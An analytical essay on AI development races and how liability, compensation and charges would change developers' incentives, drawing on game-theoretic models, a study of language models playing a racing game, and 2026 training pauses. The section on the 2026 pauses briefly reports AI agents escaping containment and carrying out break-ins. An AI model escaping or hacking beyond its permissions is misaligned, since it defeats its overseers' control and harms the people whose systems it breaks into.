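In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) ran the same game with AI language models in place of people. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time and Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite 83%, compared with 56% for the human participants. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 chose it 22% and 33% of the time.

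The models also responded differently to falling behind. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when it led and 33% when it was last. When the prompt described its executive as a risk taker, it chose Unsafe 63% of the time when it led and 50% when it was last.

These runs are weak evidence of how companies behave. Pham and colleagues checked whether one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, understood the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly updated the state of the race only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs 17% of the time. A model that can't work out the penalty may be choosing Unsafe for unrelated reasons.

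### A prize that only the winner gets

A large enough prize can outweigh any liability. In Tan's example, deploying AI costs 10, a disaster costs each player 100, and the AI has an 80% chance of being safe. A liability of 200 raises the racing threshold from 12.5 to 62.5, which is the joint threshold. Both players still race if the prize is worth 200.

Stopping the companies would take a liability of 750, because each extra unit of prize requires four more units of liability. If the AI had a 99% chance of being safe, each extra unit would require 99. Deterring a company that trusts its own model therefore takes a far larger liability.

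Letting the players race for a prize of 200 is not a failure if the whole prize is new value, because deployment then leaves them better off in total. But some of a winner's gain comes at the loser's expense. Suppose the follower would lose 40 in customers and influence if the leader had safe AI. With the liability of 200 in place, the racing threshold falls from 62.5 to 22.5 because following is worse, and the joint threshold rises to 102.5 because part of the prize is no longer a joint gain. Damages do not correct this, because courts make companies pay for the harm their products cause, not for taking customers with a better product.

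Gan finds one way to remove the contest without limiting anyone's speed. If every lab published its capability findings at once, no lab could get ahead, and all of them would slow to the pace set by the common rule. In practice, labs would publish late or keep some research private, and foreign rivals would read the results too. Strict liability might also work against this remedy because it discourages open release.

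### The belief that a rival would be less careful

Some people race because they think a rival's AI would be more dangerous than their own. Tan calls this extra incentive a "saviour premium". It equals the cost of a disaster multiplied by the difference between the chance that their own AI is safe and the chance that the rival's is.

Suppose a company gives its own AI an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's 70%. The premium is the loss from a disaster, 100, times the 0.1 difference in safety. That comes to 10, which equals the cost of deployment. Without liability, the company's racing threshold therefore falls from 12.5 to zero, and it would deploy AI of any value to keep its rival from going first. The premium also grows with the size of the disaster, so the people who fear a catastrophe most have the strongest reason to deploy quickly.

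Here is how several charges change the threshold, worked out from Tan's equations.

| What the leader pays after a disaster | Threshold if both AIs seem 80% safe | Threshold if the rival's seems 70% safe |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.5 | 0 |
| 200 | 62.5 | 50 |
| 250 | 75 | 62.5 |
| 100 to the follower | 62.5 | 62.5 |

The liability of 200 that was right for equally careful players now raises the threshold to only 50, short of the joint threshold of 62.5. A regulator would have to raise the liability to 250 to offset the company's distrust of its rival, and would have to know how strong that distrust was.

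Compensation works better. If the leader has to pay the follower's loss in full, the follower no longer needs to worry about how careful its rival is, and the premium disappears. But this holds only if the rival can pay. If the company expected to pay its own damages but thought a disaster would bankrupt its rival, its threshold would fall to 25. Compensation also wouldn't reassure someone who fears for humanity as a whole, and not just for the company's losses.

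Tan gives examples of executives who reason this way. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has argued that the company needs to be at the frontier to influence the industry's safety standards. Elon Musk presented xAI as a correction to rivals whose AI he thought misaligned, and Sam Altman has described an American lead as protection against authoritarian AI. All three had an interest in justifying their companies' speed, so their statements do not prove that they would slow down if they trusted their rivals.

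### Firms that may not survive a delay

A start-up loses everything whether it runs out of money or causes a disaster that bankrupts it. If waiting makes it much more likely to run out of money, the threat of a ruinous damages bill may not deter it from racing.

A start-up might have a 20% chance of failing for lack of investment if it releases its model now and a 40% chance if it tests for another quarter. Testing would halve the chance of a disaster that would bankrupt it. If the chance of disaster is 1% now, the start-up has a 79% chance of surviving if it releases and a 60% chance if it waits. To maximize its chance of survival, it would wait only if the chance of disaster from releasing now were above 40%. Larger damages would make no difference, because the owners already lose the whole company in a disaster.

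Trout lists survival among the pressures that distort a firm's choice of care. This pressure probably affects Anthropic less now than in 2025, because the company has much more cash. It remains a plausible motive for smaller developers, or for any company that would need new investors within the year. Under an insurance mandate, an insurer could still stop such a company by refusing to cover it.

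### Founders who underestimate the danger

In the saviour example, each company may think that its own AI is 80% safe and its rival's 70% safe, but they cannot both be right. If both AIs are really 70% safe, the joint threshold is 100, but with a liability of 200 each company would deploy at 50. Each has overestimated its own AI's safety and the difference between the two AIs, and both errors lead it to deploy sooner.

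Trout expects overconfidence to be common in a young industry with many start-ups. He also points to availability bias, the tendency to judge a danger by how easily examples come to mind. No AI catastrophe has happened yet, so founders have no example to recall.

A race also gives the most optimistic competitor the most influence. Suppose five developers could each pay for a $1 trillion disaster in full, and another quarter of testing would cost $2 billion and halve the risk. They estimate the risk of releasing now at 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 4%. Only the most optimistic one releases, because it thinks waiting would save $1 billion in expected damages. If its release then raises the cost of waiting to $6 billion for the others, two more release. At the group's average estimate of 1.54%, waiting would have saved $7.7 billion, so the five would have tested if they had averaged their estimates.

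Higher damages can offset developers' optimism about risk only if someone knows how optimistic they are. If a founder puts the risk at a tenth of its real level, damages must be ten times as large to have the same effect, and the developer may not be able to pay them. A premium based on an insurer's estimate avoids this problem, as does a deposit that the developer forfeits by releasing without a certificate.

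### Rivals abroad

In Tan's race between the United States and China, suppose American courts imposed the liability of 200 and Chinese courts imposed nothing. The American threshold would be 62.5. The Chinese threshold would be 12.5 if China feared that the Americans might go first.

If China knew that the Americans would hold back, however, it would have less reason to hurry. It could wait until it expected to gain from deployment, which in the example happens at 37.5. Tan similarly argues that a country whose monitoring confirms that its rival is far from deployment can stop racing and weigh its own gains and losses. One-sided liability might therefore slow both countries, though it would let the country without liability go first.

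An American government is unlikely to accept that trade, especially if it also believes that Chinese AI would be less safe. The calm might not last either. Tan warns that a lagging country may rush out an unsafe system in self-defence when it sees its rival close to deployment. Congress has exempted suppliers of medical implants from liability, and it might do the same for AI developers that seemed to be losing to China.

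### Work for governments

Governments can also remove liability for work they want done. In Boyle v. United Technologies (1988), a co-pilot of a US Marine helicopter survived a crash at sea but drowned because he could not get out. His family blamed the escape hatch, which opened outwards against the water. The Supreme Court held that a military contractor is not liable for design defects if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned of dangers it knew about and the government did not.

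A developer that sells the army access to a general-purpose model would struggle to use this defence, because no official specifies how such a model will behave. It would have a better chance with a system built to military requirements. Congress can also grant immunity directly. A 2005 law on public health emergencies protected the makers of covid vaccines from almost all damages claims, with an exception for wilful misconduct. The government wanted the vaccines quickly and did not want lawsuits to delay them. If it wanted AI as urgently, it might remove developers' liability just when the race was fastest.

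### Why OpenAI and Anthropic paused in 2026

Some developers did slow down in 2026, which suggests that these motives do not always prevail. In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of the training for its latest models, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September OpenAI paused more training after another agent escaped, then shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

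The companies cited safety and security. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said that the shelved model had fallen short of its standards and that the company would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. The companies did not mention legal exposure in these explanations, but companies seldom admit that they fear being sued, partly because a victim's lawyers could quote the admission.

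The timing gives a little more evidence that something other than liability prompted the pauses. The first lawsuit over the break-ins came on 29 September, after all these pauses had begun. OpenAI's lawyers could have seen it coming, since Florida had already sued the company over ChatGPT, but nobody had yet shown that a court would make a developer pay for what its agents did. Damage to the company's reputation, pressure from politicians and employees, and real alarm among its executives are at least as likely to explain the pauses. If so, developers have reasons for caution that do not depend on damages, although they acted on them only after a public attack.

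The pauses were also short. A company that stops part of its training for two weeks gives up much less than one that delays a model for a quarter, and the developers could meanwhile continue other work.

In February, Anthropic had weakened its own commitment to longer pauses by rewriting its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments. According to Semafor, it dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A pause that depends on having a lead is least likely in a close race, where racing risk is probably highest.

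### Charging every domestic rival

Anthropic's condition can also support the case for liability. A developer that pauses alone loses ground to its rivals, but a rule that charges every domestic developer gives domestic rivals a reason to slow down too, which reduces the disadvantage of pausing.

In Gan's model of three labs, a lab that slows down alone reduces the risk much less than if its rivals slowed down too. If one lab cuts its capability research to 5% of its computing power, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 44%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 65%. If all three cut to 5%, the chance falls to 40%. Even a lab that cuts to 0.06% reduces the risk by only 27% as much as if all three did the same.

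A charge is weaker than a limit because each lab still chooses its own speed. In Gan's model, a lab's chance of winning depends on how far ahead it finishes, so a month's lead helps it as much against two slow rivals as against two fast ones. That is why labs that each count the full risk to the others slow only to 3.1%, rather than to the 0.06% under the common rule.

The charge may benefit the start-up more than the larger labs. The estimate that the start-up had a 40% chance of failing after a delay was based on investors being able to move their money to a faster company. If the charge made every rival wait too, the chance of failure might be only 22%, compared with 20% for an immediate release. The start-up would then test its model if it put the chance of disaster above about 5%, instead of 40%. A foreign developer not subject to the charge could still attract the investors, the customers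 or both.
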